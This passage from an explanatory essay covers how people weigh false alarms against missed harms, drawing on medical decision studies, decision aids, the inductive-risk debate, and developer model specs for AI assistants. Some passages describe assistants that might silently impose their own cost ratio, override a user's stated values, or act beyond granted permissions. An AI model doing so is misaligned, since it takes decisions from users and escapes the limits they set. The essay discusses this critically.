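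Schwartz and colleagues also asked whether the women would want treatment for this condition at various chances that it would become invasive. At a 1% chance, 42% chose treatment, and at a 33% chance, 78% did. The 42% had a treatment threshold of 1% or less, so they considered a missed treatment at least 99 times as bad as a needless one. The 22% who did not choose treatment at a 33% chance had a threshold above 33%, so they considered a missed treatment at most about twice as bad.

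Women who have had a false positive also differ in how much it distressed them. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 such women in Norway. Seven described it as the worst thing they had ever experienced, but most remembered it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% would attend screening again. Findings differ on how long the distress lasts. According to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, two European studies found psychological effects three years later, while an American one found that the added anxiety was gone within a year.

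### Strokes, bleeds and life support

The same pattern appears when both errors can be serious. For *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (2001), Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues interviewed 61 patients and 63 physicians in Nova Scotia about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The drug warfarin prevents about two thirds of these strokes but causes bleeding. The patients had heart disease that put them at high risk of atrial fibrillation. The researchers chose patients who had not yet had to decide about warfarin, because people who have already made a decision tend to interpret the facts in a way that supports it.

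The interviewers narrowed down each person's threshold by alternating between high and low numbers. In one scenario, warfarin caused two extra severe bleeds per 100 people over two years, and the participant had to decide how many strokes it must prevent to be worth taking. On average, patients required it to prevent 1.8 strokes and physicians 2.5. Since warfarin prevents 68% of strokes, the patients' answers correspond to treating when the risk of stroke without the drug is at least about 2.6%, and the physicians' answers to treating when it is at least about 3.7%.

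In another scenario, treatment prevented eight strokes per 100 people, and patients and physicians said how many extra severe bleeds they would accept in return. Patients accepted 17.4 on average and physicians 10.3. Of the patients, 57% accepted 22, the highest number tested, so they considered a stroke at least 2.75 times as bad as a severe bleed (22 ÷ 8).

Individual answers varied much more than these averages, ranging from 1 to 22 extra bleeds among both patients and physicians. Someone who would accept one extra bleed but not two to prevent eight strokes either considers a bleed more than four times as bad as a stroke or strongly dislikes taking warfarin. If doctors relied on their own values, two patients with the same values could therefore get opposite advice. Physicians who had treated more people with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeding, so a doctor's caseload may also affect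 the advice a patient gets.

Answers also depend on which bleed the question describes. In a choice experiment with 152 patients and 164 physicians, *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* found that the two groups again had different preferences. The patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the weight of a major bleed outside the skull, but 16 times the weight of a less serious bleed that still needed attention. An adviser who asks how a patient feels about "bleeding" could get answers that differ sixfold only because of which bleed the patient imagined.

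Patients in all these studies leaned toward action more than their advisers did, but that isn't a general rule. Scandrett, Joyce and Emanuel (2014), in *Intervention thresholds*, asked 52 chronically ill outpatients which of 11 interventions, from antibiotics to major surgery, they would accept in each of four grave situations, such as a coma with a small chance of full recovery. Seventeen declined at least 90% of everything offered, while four accepted at least 90%. Even in the coma with some chance of recovery, 40% declined resuscitation.

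The sample probably leans toward people who want less treatment, since only 52 of the 556 people invited took part, and about two thirds of those 52 already had a living will. Still, an adviser who had concluded from cancer screening that patients want everything done would have been badly wrong about a third of this group. Fewer than one in five had discussed such care with a doctor. Tom Fahey, a lecturer in primary care, observed in a commentary published with the warfarin study that differences between patients' and professionals' preferences are hard to predict and vary in direction from one condition to another.

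Clinicians tend to lean the same way when the adviser is a computer program. *Navigating the Complexity of Lung Cancer Surveillance Practices* (Woo, Conover and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 clinicians in California about a hypothetical tool that would estimate a lung cancer survivor's risk of another cancer. Most wanted the tool to err toward false positives. Most also opposed giving patients the risk figures directly, because patients might misread them or become anxious. Together, these preferences would let clinicians choose which errors the tool favors and leave patients without the number they would need to question that choice.

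The study is small, and some participants had helped develop a similar tool. The interviewers also asked only which error the clinicians preferred. "More false positives" could mean two or two thousand needless scans for each cancer caught, so the answers would not be enough to set a threshold.

### When the doctor guesses

An adviser who doesn't ask has to guess, and doctors can guess badly. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of those considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did.

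Mulley and colleagues call this kind of mistake a preference misdiagnosis. They illustrate it with two women who have surgery for breast cancer. Linda later learns that she doesn't have cancer and that someone mixed up the biopsy results. The hospital opens an inquiry, and she considers suing. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer. After her operation, she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy to slow the disease, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realizes that she would have chosen the same if she had thought it through, but she keeps this to herself. Both women had an operation they didn't need, but only Linda's case leads to any changes, because Susan's doctor has no way of knowing that the advice was wrong.

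How often this happens is hard to measure, for the same reason. Besides the gaps between doctors' beliefs and patients' answers, Mulley and colleagues point to patients who change their minds after learning more. When men with an enlarged prostate learned how surgery can affect sexual function, 40% fewer preferred it. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid lowered the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%. Their remaining evidence is geographical variation, such as an almost tenfold difference across England in the rate of one angina procedure in 2010. This is weaker support because, as they recognize, such differences can also come from uncertainty about what the treatment does and from the local supply of specialists.

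Their remedy is a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. The doctor should first set aside questions such as "What would I do?", since the patient may value the outcomes differently. The doctor then makes a provisional guess, based on what well-informed patients with the same illness have said or chosen. Mulley and colleagues admitted that such data hardly existed in 2012. They also wanted it to come from people who were ill, because they doubted the value of healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions. This requirement would exclude several of the studies above.

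The doctor then tests the guess in a three-part conversation. In "team talk", the doctor explains that there is more than one reasonable option and that the best choice depends on what matters to the patient. In "option talk", the doctor describes the benefits and harms of each option, including doing nothing for now, and watches how the patient reacts. A reaction to a particular side effect may reveal more than an answer to a general question about values. In "decision talk", the patient either chooses or asks for a recommendation. A doctor who is not yet sure of the patient's priorities should say so and ask more before recommending an option.

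Deciding together in this way is called shared decision-making, and the three-talk model is a way of teaching it. Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, revised the model after consulting 19 key informants, various interested communities and 316 clinicians. Among other changes, they added an explicit step for eliciting the patient's goals, so the earlier version had taught doctors to discuss options without clearly telling them to ask what the patient was trying to achieve. Trials are needed to show whether a model leads to better decisions for patients, since consultation can show only that clinicians find it sensible.

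### Decision aids

Most of the trials concern patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or web tools that state the decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out which of these matter most to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, pooled the evidence for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research. They included 209 trials, covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants, that compared decision aids with usual care, which often included some general information.

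| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, on a 100-point scale | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed, on a 100-point scale | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values, on a 100-point scale | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
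| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret (the emotion) about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |
| Length of consultation, aid used during it | 1.5 minutes longer | 8 |
| Length of consultation, aid used beforehand | No clear difference | 5 |

The two rows on feeling uninformed and unclear cover parts of decisional conflict, a person's sense of being unsure about a choice. Stacey and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as high for knowledge, risk perception and decisional conflict. They rate it as only moderate for whether choices match values, which is the result that matters most here and draws on 21 of the 209 trials.

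These results also don't isolate the effect of asking, because a decision aid both informs people and asks them questions. A person who learns that an operation often causes incontinence may choose differently without any help in working out their values. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of asking. It reviews 43 trials of explicit values clarification methods, which are exercises that people do to work out what matters to them. They might rate outcomes on a scale, rank them, list pros and cons, choose between invented treatments, or answer a standard gamble (a choice between living with an illness and risking death for a cure). The control groups got no such exercise or were only encouraged to think about their values.

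The exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). They also reduced decisional conflict slightly. The 4-point reduction is a modest gain for one part of a decision aid, and the evidence comes from only 11 trials, many of them with fairly similar participants making imaginary decisions.

The exercises that worked best used decision analysis, in which people rate how much each outcome matters and a model calculates which option suits those ratings. Witteman and colleagues suspect that this success is partly circular. If an exercise tells people which option fits their ratings and researchers then check whether they chose that option, a good score may show only that people followed the advice. The method also fixes the list of outcomes in advance, so someone whose main worry isn't on the list may get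 a precise recommendation that ignores that worry.

Discussing values with little or no structure gave weak results overall. One British trial, of 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding, was an exception. Some of the women received information and an interview about their preferences. Among those interviewed, the rate of surgery fell from 48% to 38%, and overall costs fell too. Information alone did not affect the women's choices. This is the clearest sign in either review that a conversation about values can affect choices when information alone doesn't, although a lower rate of surgery doesn't prove that each woman got what suited her.

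Asking can also help people choose without making them feel any clearer. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 282 people who currently or previously had a cancer other than lung cancer. Participants imagined that they had early lung cancer and could choose surgery or a precise form of radiotherapy, with about equal chances of survival. One group only read about the treatments. A second group also ranked six features, such as side effects and certainty of success. A third group compared 12 pairs of unlabeled treatments, which software chose based on their earlier answers, and then saw which features had mattered most in their choices.

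Neither ranking nor the paired comparisons reduced decisional conflict or made people feel clearer about their values on average. Ranking helped older participants feel clearer but made younger ones feel less clear. The paired comparisons led to more choices that matched people's values than reading alone did. That finding is tentative because the researchers devised their measure of a match after collecting the data. They also inferred values from the paired comparisons in one group and from rankings in the others, so the difference between groups may come partly from how they measured values.

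### Delegation, time and measurement

Many patients would rather have the doctor decide. Mulley and colleagues say that a patient who asks for a recommendation should get one, without being made to feel inferior for asking. The doctor still needs to know the patient's priorities, but a frightened patient can answer one or two questions about which outcomes they most want to avoid, then let the doctor weigh the options. Witteman and colleagues also don't assume that everyone should deliberate over every option.

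The trials suggest that some people leave the decision to the clinician only because they know too little to take part. Decision aids reduced the share of people who left the decision to the clinician by 28%, so roughly seven in ten of those who would have done so without an aid still did with one. Any system that depends on users wanting to take part will fail most of this group.

Doctors also object that they don't have the time. Using the aid adds an average of 1.5 minutes, which is small but not trivial in a ten-minute appointment. Giving patients the aid beforehand may avoid the extra time, but the evidence for that comes from only 420 people and is compatible with anything from eight minutes saved to two minutes added. In the British trial of heavy bleeding, clinicians more often felt that consultations had run longer than usual.

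An aid that adds a minute or two also produces nothing as exact as the thresholds in the warfarin study. Those interviews averaged 64 minutes for patients, including consent and a test of mental function, and 25 minutes for physicians, who did neither during the interview. In practice, a doctor can hope to learn which outcome a patient fears more and perhaps roughly how much more. As the card example showed, that is often enough to choose between two actions, but not when the probability lies close to the patient's threshold.

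The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has a good way to check whether a choice matches a person's values. Researchers need a measure of the values that is independent of the choice, and they disagree about how to get one, or whether they can. Witteman and colleagues want future trials to report decisional conflict, the decision itself, its match with stated values, and later regret, so that conclusions don't depend on a single measure.

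Each of these measures has a weakness. People can feel clear about a choice that doesn't suit them, and the lung cancer experiment suggests they can also feel unclear about one that does. Decision aids made no clear difference to regret in the Cochrane review, which is some evidence against the idea that they prevent many cases like Susan's. But regret may take time to develop. In one trial reviewed by Witteman and colleagues, a values exercise reduced regret only after a year. There is strong evidence that decision aids leave people better informed, but weaker evidence that asking about values leads them to better choices.

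Asking can also hurt patients. In a trial with 99 people who had advanced gastrointestinal cancer, discussing their values improved communication about future care but increased their distress. Stacey and colleagues found no added regret, but regret is different from distress, and a leaflet about screening is less upsetting than a conversation about dying.

### With software in the clinician's place

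Some of these findings should also apply to AI assistants. People disagree just as much about how bad each error would be whether a doctor or a chatbot advises them, so an assistant that applies one cost ratio to everyone will misjudge many of its users. The order of the conversation should matter too, because people gave different answers once they had heard about the harms of colonoscopy, prostate surgery or treatment for an abnormality that might never have become dangerous. An assistant that asks for a cost ratio before explaining what each error would involve may therefore record an opinion that the user would soon revise.

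Software is also well suited to the exercises that gave the best results. It can collect ratings, calculate which option fits those ratings and show the user why. Unlike a printed worksheet, a chat assistant can let people add a concern its designers left out. Patients already use many decision aids on their own, and Yılmaz and colleagues ran their whole experiment online.

The trials can't show how well decision aids work when no clinician is involved. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes them as a supplement to a consultation, not a replacement for one. People who misunderstood a leaflet could still talk to a doctor before having an operation, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to go to the emergency department may act on the answer within minutes.

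The studies of thresholds also relied on people to check that participants understood. Boone and colleagues used interviewers for all 75 patients because they expected a postal questionnaire to confuse many of them, and three still gave no consistent answers. Devereaux and colleagues excluded people who had limited English, scored low on the test of mental function, or answered either of two check questions wrongly. A public assistant will have users from all of these groups. It could easily copy the check questions, for instance by offering a choice in which one option is better in every respect. But it can't see a patient flinch at the mention of a side effect, the kind of cue Mulley and colleagues want doctors to watch for during option talk.

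The accuracy of the information is another difference. Developers of decision aids settle the facts beforehand, and doctors, patients and researchers all helped choose the content of the lung cancer aid. A chat assistant composes its explanation during the conversation. If it gets the risk of a complication wrong, a user's sincere answer about the costs of error may still lead to the wrong choice.

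Preference misdiagnosis may be even harder to detect in software than in medicine. Susan accepted her doctor's advice and might well have rated the consultation highly that day, but her doctor had a chance of learning about the mistake at the next appointment. A company that judges its assistant by such ratings would count a case like hers as a success.

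## Should an adviser ask for the costs, assume them, or report only the probability?

Susan's doctor might have prevented her operation without asking about her values, just by telling her the likely outcome of each treatment and letting her choose. An AI assistant could do the same, so the evidence that people weigh errors differently doesn't by itself show that an assistant should ask users how they weigh them. The table shows four policies applied to the card payment with a 15% chance of being fraud.

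| Policy | What the assistant does | Who weighs the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the costs | Asks how bad a needless freeze would be compared with a missed fraud, then freezes the card or leaves it open | The cardholder, beforehand |
| State a default | Freezes the card and explains that it treats a missed fraud as ten times as bad as a needless freeze | The developer |
| Report the probability | Tells the cardholder that the chance of fraud is 15% | The cardholder, when choosing |
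| Give conditional advice | Recommends a freeze if a needless one would cost less than about a sixth of a missed fraud | The cardholder, by comparing the two errors |

Reporting only the probability looks like the most modest policy because the assistant sticks to the facts, though philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an expert can do that.

### The dispute over inductive risk

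Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis when the evidence is incomplete. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't handle this risk without making value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a decision threshold, just as freezing a card does.

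Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both uses will then give the wrong answer to either the doctor or the vet. Jeffrey's solution was to give both the same probability and let each apply their own values.

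Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that reporting a probability of 15% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, which again requires judging how sure is sure enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His answer seems correct but incomplete, since a person can bet at odds of 4 to 1 without first establishing that 4 to 1 is the correct degree of confidence. Still, Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted others, including that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. Assistants write in much the same way. An answer about how to unfreeze a card might contain a dozen flat statements, and attaching a probability to each would make it unreadable.

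Bruce Wavell objected that Rudner's argument covers only hypotheses accepted for social or medical purposes, not those accepted to advance knowledge. His objection may exempt pure science from the argument, but not an assistant advising someone about a payment or chest pain.

A later criticism concerns the evidence from which experts calculate the probability. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers tried, without complete success, to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims. Her best-known example, from earlier work, is research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which growths were malignant, and someone had to classify the borderline growths before anyone could calculate a risk. Regulators are more likely to restrict a harmless dose if those growths are called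 malignant, and to permit a harmful one if they are called benign.

Triage has the same problem. In the larger set of ChatGPT Health cases, physicians were unsure whether 448 of the 1,248 variants needed the emergency department at once. Suppose that of 100 patients with the same symptoms, 10 clearly need it and another 10 are borderline. The chance of an emergency is then 20% if borderline cases count as emergencies and 10% if they don't. A patient who considers a missed emergency six times as bad as a needless visit should go if the chance is above 1/7, or about 14%, so her decision depends on how the borderline cases were labeled. If the labelers counted them as emergencies out of caution, she would be adding her own caution to theirs without knowing it.

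Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge a claim, for example by giving a range or stating an assumption, until nobody could reasonably doubt it. In the triage example, an assistant could report that the chance is 10% if only clear cases count and 20% if borderline ones do too. This handles the labeling problem well, but hedging can make a claim less useful. "Between 1% and 60%" is very safe to assert about a payment, but almost no cardholder could use it. Choosing how far to hedge means weighing the risk of misleading people against the risk of telling them nothing, so a smaller value judgment remains.

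The problem is worse for advisers than for researchers, because advisers can't always choose the form of their report. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* builds on this point to argue that science advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, even though critics were right to criticize Rudner's original argument. For example, a banking app might have room only for the labels "low risk" and "high risk". A 15% chance of fraud has to get one of these labels, and the better choice depends on which misunderstanding would do more harm.

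These critics show that a reported probability already contains some value judgments, but not that the assistant may as well choose the action too. In the triage example, the labeling of borderline cases doubled the probability. Thresholds for acting vary more, differing sevenfold between the two cardholders and about twentyfold among the patients considering an anticoagulant. A user who chooses the action therefore still decides much of what people disagree about, and the assistant can disclose how it counted the borderline cases.

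### Conditional advice

A more practical weakness of Jeffrey's policy is that many people don't know what to do with a figure like 15%. Conditional advice does part of the work for them. Rearranging the decision rule shows that acting has the lower expected cost when

c_FP / c_FN < p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds of fraud. At a 15% chance, the odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, slightly more than a sixth. The assistant can therefore advise the cardholder to freeze the card if a needless freeze would cost them less than about a sixth as much as a missed fraud. A needless freeze would cost the person at home a twentieth as much, so they should freeze the card. It would cost the traveler half as much, so they should not. The same advice is right for both of them, as Jeffrey wanted, and neither has to tell the assistant about their circumstances.

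The form also works well when the probability is uncertain. If the chance of fraud is between 10% and 20%, the odds are between a ninth and a quarter. A cardholder should then freeze the card if a needless freeze would be less than a ninth as bad as a missed fraud, and leave it open if it would be more than a quarter as bad. Only people in between are left without an answer, and neither of the two cardholders is among them. Betz recommends this kind of hedge, and it loses little of its usefulness here because it is stated in terms of the person's decision.

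But it still requires people to compare two errors, and a quantity like "a sixth of a missed fraud" is hard to picture. The assistant could instead name circumstances, such as by suggesting a freeze unless the cardholder is away from home with no other card. That is much easier to follow, though the assistant is then guessing which circumstances matter and how much. Chatbots already give conditional advice about facts, for instance when they tell a patient to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading is high. The number of conditions grows with the number of possible actions. Four levels of urgency would need three comparisons, and few patients would read them all.

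### When to ask about costs instead of the decision

Suppose the cardholder understands what a 15% chance means and has only this one payment to consider. The assistant could ask how much worse a missed fraud would be than a needless freeze. The person at home would answer "twenty times", which puts the threshold for freezing at 4.8%, so the assistant would recommend a freeze. Or the assistant could ask, "Would you freeze the card at a 15% chance of fraud?" and the same person would say yes. For a single decision, the second question gives the assistant all it would have learned from the threshold.

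A yes-or-no question may yield more information than asking for the two costs, because the person answering can take into account a worry that those costs leave out, such as the embarrassment of a declined card at a business dinner. They also don't have to invent a number.

Asking about costs has an advantage when decisions repeat. If a user says yes to acting on a payment with a 15% chance of fraud, the adviser can infer a yes for any payment with a higher chance, as long as the costs stay the same, but it can't infer the answer for one with an 8% chance. If it knows the user's cost ratio, it can decide in all of these cases. For an assistant that watches an account all year, one question about costs could replace dozens about individual payments, although the answer will need updating when the cardholder goes abroad.

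Asking for the costs can also help people who handle probabilities badly. Someone who hears a 15% chance of fraud as "probably fine" might leave their card open even though a missed fraud would hurt them twenty times as much as an unnecessary freeze. If they can describe the two errors sensibly, software can combine their answer with the probability. This works only for people who judge costs more reliably than probabilities, and most people may not.

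The case for knowing the costs is clearest when an assistant acts alone. Jeffrey's reply to Rudner works because a doctor or a vet can receive the probability and decide. An assistant that detects a suspicious payment at three in the morning may have nobody to tell about a 15% probability of fraud. Jeffrey himself observed that commitment doesn't always come in degrees, since a skater who is unsure of the ice can't choose to fall only partway in. Similarly, the assistant must either freeze the card or leave it open, and both choices have an expected cost.

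Jeffrey did allow scientists a second role, in which they make a separate decision for each use of a hypothesis. That role requires knowing the values at stake in each case. An AI agent is designed for this role, so it has to get the costs from the user or use a default.

### Stated defaults

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, the triage study that recovered the models' cost ratios, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) recommend that a system learn the user's priorities before it advises. If nobody has specified the trade-off, the system should ask or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. They don't believe any one ratio suits everyone. A packed city hospital and a rural clinic could reasonably want different ratios, and so could a worried parent and a public agency that pays for care.

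Their results make a cautious default look attractive. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. That is unusual, and it may not hold for other systems. The other models they compared with ChatGPT Health caught 94% to 100% of emergencies without being told any costs, but sent 12% to 28% of the remaining patients to the emergency department.

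Those percentages come from a test set in which one case in nine was an emergency. If only one message in a hundred were an emergency and the same rates held, a model would send about 12 to 28 people on needless visits for each emergency it caught. Someone who considered a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless visit would do better to ignore the model. A default that seems sensible on a test set where emergencies are common may therefore be far too cautious for the public.

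Jeffrey considered a similar way around the problem for science: accepting hypotheses only by the most stringent standard that any user might need. He rejected it because the choice would be wrong for everyone with a less stringent standard. If an assistant applied the at-home cardholder's cost ratio to everyone, it would freeze the traveler's card at 15%, at an expected cost of 8.5 units, compared with 3 for leaving it active.

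"Safety first" also works only when everyone knows which error is the dangerous one. That is usually clear in triage, but for a patient considering warfarin, wrongly declining it can lead to a stroke and wrongly taking it can lead to a severe bleed. Similarly, freezing a card protects a cardholder who is at home but could leave a traveler without money for a hotel.

A developer has to know something about the users to choose a good default. If half the cardholders with a 15% chance of fraud are traveling, freezing every card costs 4.7 units on average and leaving every card open costs 3. If only one in ten is traveling, freezing costs 1.6 and is the better default. The best default for the group is still wrong for some users, so the developer also has to let them object.

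Users can object to an assistant's default only if the assistant states it precisely. "Errs on the side of caution" is too vague to dispute. Suppose instead the assistant tells a traveler that it treats a missed fraud as ten times as bad as a needless freeze, and so freezes the card whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 9%. The traveler can then see if this doesn't suit them. Rudner similarly argued that if scientists can't avoid value judgments, objectivity requires them to be precise about which ones they are making. The assistant also needs to state its default before it acts, because a traveler who first learns of it when a hotel declines their card has had no say in the decision.

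### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people prefer. An assistant following it might infer from a flight booking that a frozen card would cause the user trouble that week.

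The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Mowshowitz (2026) compares with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also limits such guessing. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people who might not stand by their request on reflection. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and an assistant that silently applies its own cost ratio comes close to doing this.

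More detailed guidance on asking appears in the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older text is probably still a fair guide to the company's thinking. It includes elements of both asking and assuming:

- A model should assume that users have goals similar to those of an average, reasonable person, and should avoid trivial questions.
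- An agent that is unsure of the user's goals or values should be cautious and try to minimize irreversible costs.
- Before a longer task, the agent and the user should agree on a scope that settles the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values. If the preferred trade-off between side effects, cost, speed and quality is unclear, the agent should ask about it when practical.

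OpenAI also warned that constant requests for confirmation could teach people to approve everything automatically. In one of its examples, a user wants to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sends a single summary of what it will do by default, including its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights and a budget limit of $4,000, and asks for corrections. In another example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it suggests archiving them instead. Mistakenly archiving an email does much less harm than mistakenly deleting it, so the assistant has less need to know how much the user would mind a mistake.

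Assuming a user has average preferences works better for booking flights than for weighing errors. Most business travelers probably prefer to fly non-stop. But the patients in the warfarin study differed so widely in how much bleeding they would accept that an assistant that assumed the average would have been wrong about many of them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks the contrast with OpenAI's approach has if anything widened. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. The constitution acknowledges that waiting for a human reply wastes time when Claude is doing a long task on its own, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues or keeping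 its choices reversible. But it should take special care before doing anything destructive, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile then.

Both companies therefore want more checking when a mistake would be hard to undo. This is sensible, but it covers only one of the two errors. A triage tool that tells someone to stay at home takes no irreversible action, but its mistake can be fatal. In these provisions, neither company specifically tells a model to find out how a user weighs a false alarm against a miss. The provisions also describe what the companies are aiming for, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

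### Costs that fall on someone else

So far, the person stating the costs has also borne them. If the bank refunds fraud in full, a traveler could truthfully say that a missed fraud costs them nothing. Their threshold would then be 100%, and the assistant would never freeze the card. The bank loses 20 units to each missed fraud and might count a stranded customer as costing it nothing, which would put its threshold at zero. Adding both parties' losses gives 20 for a missed fraud and 10 for a needless freeze, which restores the original threshold of a third. At a 15% chance of fraud, only the bank's threshold would justify a freeze. At 40%, the combined threshold would too.

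Adding up losses like this is straightforward when they are in money, but harder when a needless hospital visit delays a stranger's treatment. OpenAI wanted agents to favor actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users, and the 2026 version includes care for people affected by a model's actions. Under these principles, third parties count, but there is no set weight for a stranger's loss relative to a user's.

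A developer has reasons not to set the weight an assistant gives to strangers in every situation. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality very broadly. Yet an assistant that gives strangers any weight has to get that weight from somewhere. When the assistant acts, law and contracts can set limits within which it applies the user's own ratio of error costs. For example, a bank might freeze every payment above a published probability of fraud and let cardholders choose their own threshold below it. When the assistant only advises, it can describe the cost to others and leave the decision to the user.

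A related problem is that institutions often deploy the assistant. According to Newsroom America's summary, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A hospital or insurer that builds a triage tool could therefore choose a cost ratio that its patients never see. The 2025 Model Spec barred models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other language model providers as a goal of their own, but that ban did not cover the interests of a business that builds on the model.

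An insurer may have legitimate reasons to discourage needless visits, since other customers pay for them. But patients will take the tool's advice as a judgment about their own interests. If the ratio reflects the insurer's costs, the tool should disclose this first, so that a patient with different priorities can seek advice elsewhere.

### Distress and dangerous answers

An anxious parent at midnight is poorly placed to answer questions about values, and often the adviser doesn't need to ask. If a child has a 60% chance of needing emergency care, going is the better choice for anyone who considers a missed emergency at least two thirds as bad as a needless trip. Practically every parent does, so asking would only cause delay. At 3%, going is better only for those who consider a missed emergency roughly 32 times as bad or worse, and parents might reasonably differ on that.

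A frightened parent may also give an answer they wouldn't give the next morning. If they insist that nothing could be worse than missing an emergency, following the formula would mean going to hospital for every cough. An assistant that quietly discounted the answer would substitute its own judgment for theirs, which OpenAI's current rules discourage. It could instead explain what the 3% means and which signs would raise it, and perhaps suggest calling a nurse. A call takes little effort and is easy to follow up, so the parent doesn't have to settle a question about values while panicking.

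Some users' answers may be symptoms of a crisis. For example, a suicidal person might say that it wouldn't matter if help came too late. Taken literally, this puts the cost of a false negative near zero and the threshold for getting help near 100%, a threshold no responsible adviser would apply. But a low cost of missed treatment isn't in itself a sign of crisis, since many of the chronically ill outpatients whom Scandrett and colleagues questioned would also decline treatment that might save them. Both answers could produce the same number, so an assistant has to consider how the person arrived at it. When it can't tell and a life is in immediate danger, it should urge the person to get help.

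A user's calm, sincere answer about costs can also lead an assistant to harm other people. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to screen applicants and explains that a tenant who doesn't pay costs 200 times as much as turning away a reliable one, because another applicant always comes along. Given those costs, the assistant should recommend rejecting anyone whose chance of not paying is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the landlord has left out the harm to reliable applicants who are rejected. Better elicitation would help the assistant serve the landlord more faithfully, but protecting applicants requires limits that the landlord can't change by restating the costs.

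An assistant also shouldn't treat an answer about costs as permission to act. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has moved its rule on controlling side effects from the level that users can't override to one that they can override explicitly. A user who says they wouldn't mind losing a few old emails hasn't authorized an agent to delete ten years of mail. Under the 2025 rules, an agent had to stay within the agreed scope even if going beyond it seemed best for the user. A cost ratio can help an agent choose among the actions that the user has allowed, but it can't add to them. If an assistant has permission only to read an account and sees a payment with a 90% chance of being fraud, it should alert the cardholder but take no action on the card.

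## How can a person's costs be measured, and can the answers be trusted?

An assistant must learn a cardholder's cost ratio before applying it, but few people have ever put a number on how much a frozen card would bother them. Economists, doctors and computer scientists have developed many ways to ask. The table shows seven of them applied to the card example, with the answers the two cardholders would give if they knew their own costs exactly. Here, a missed fraud means only the loss that a freeze would have prevented.

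| Technique | Sample question | At home | Traveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratio | How many times worse would a missed fraud be than a needless freeze? | 20 | 2 |
| Indifference probability | How likely would fraud have to be before you wanted a freeze? | About 5% | About 33% |
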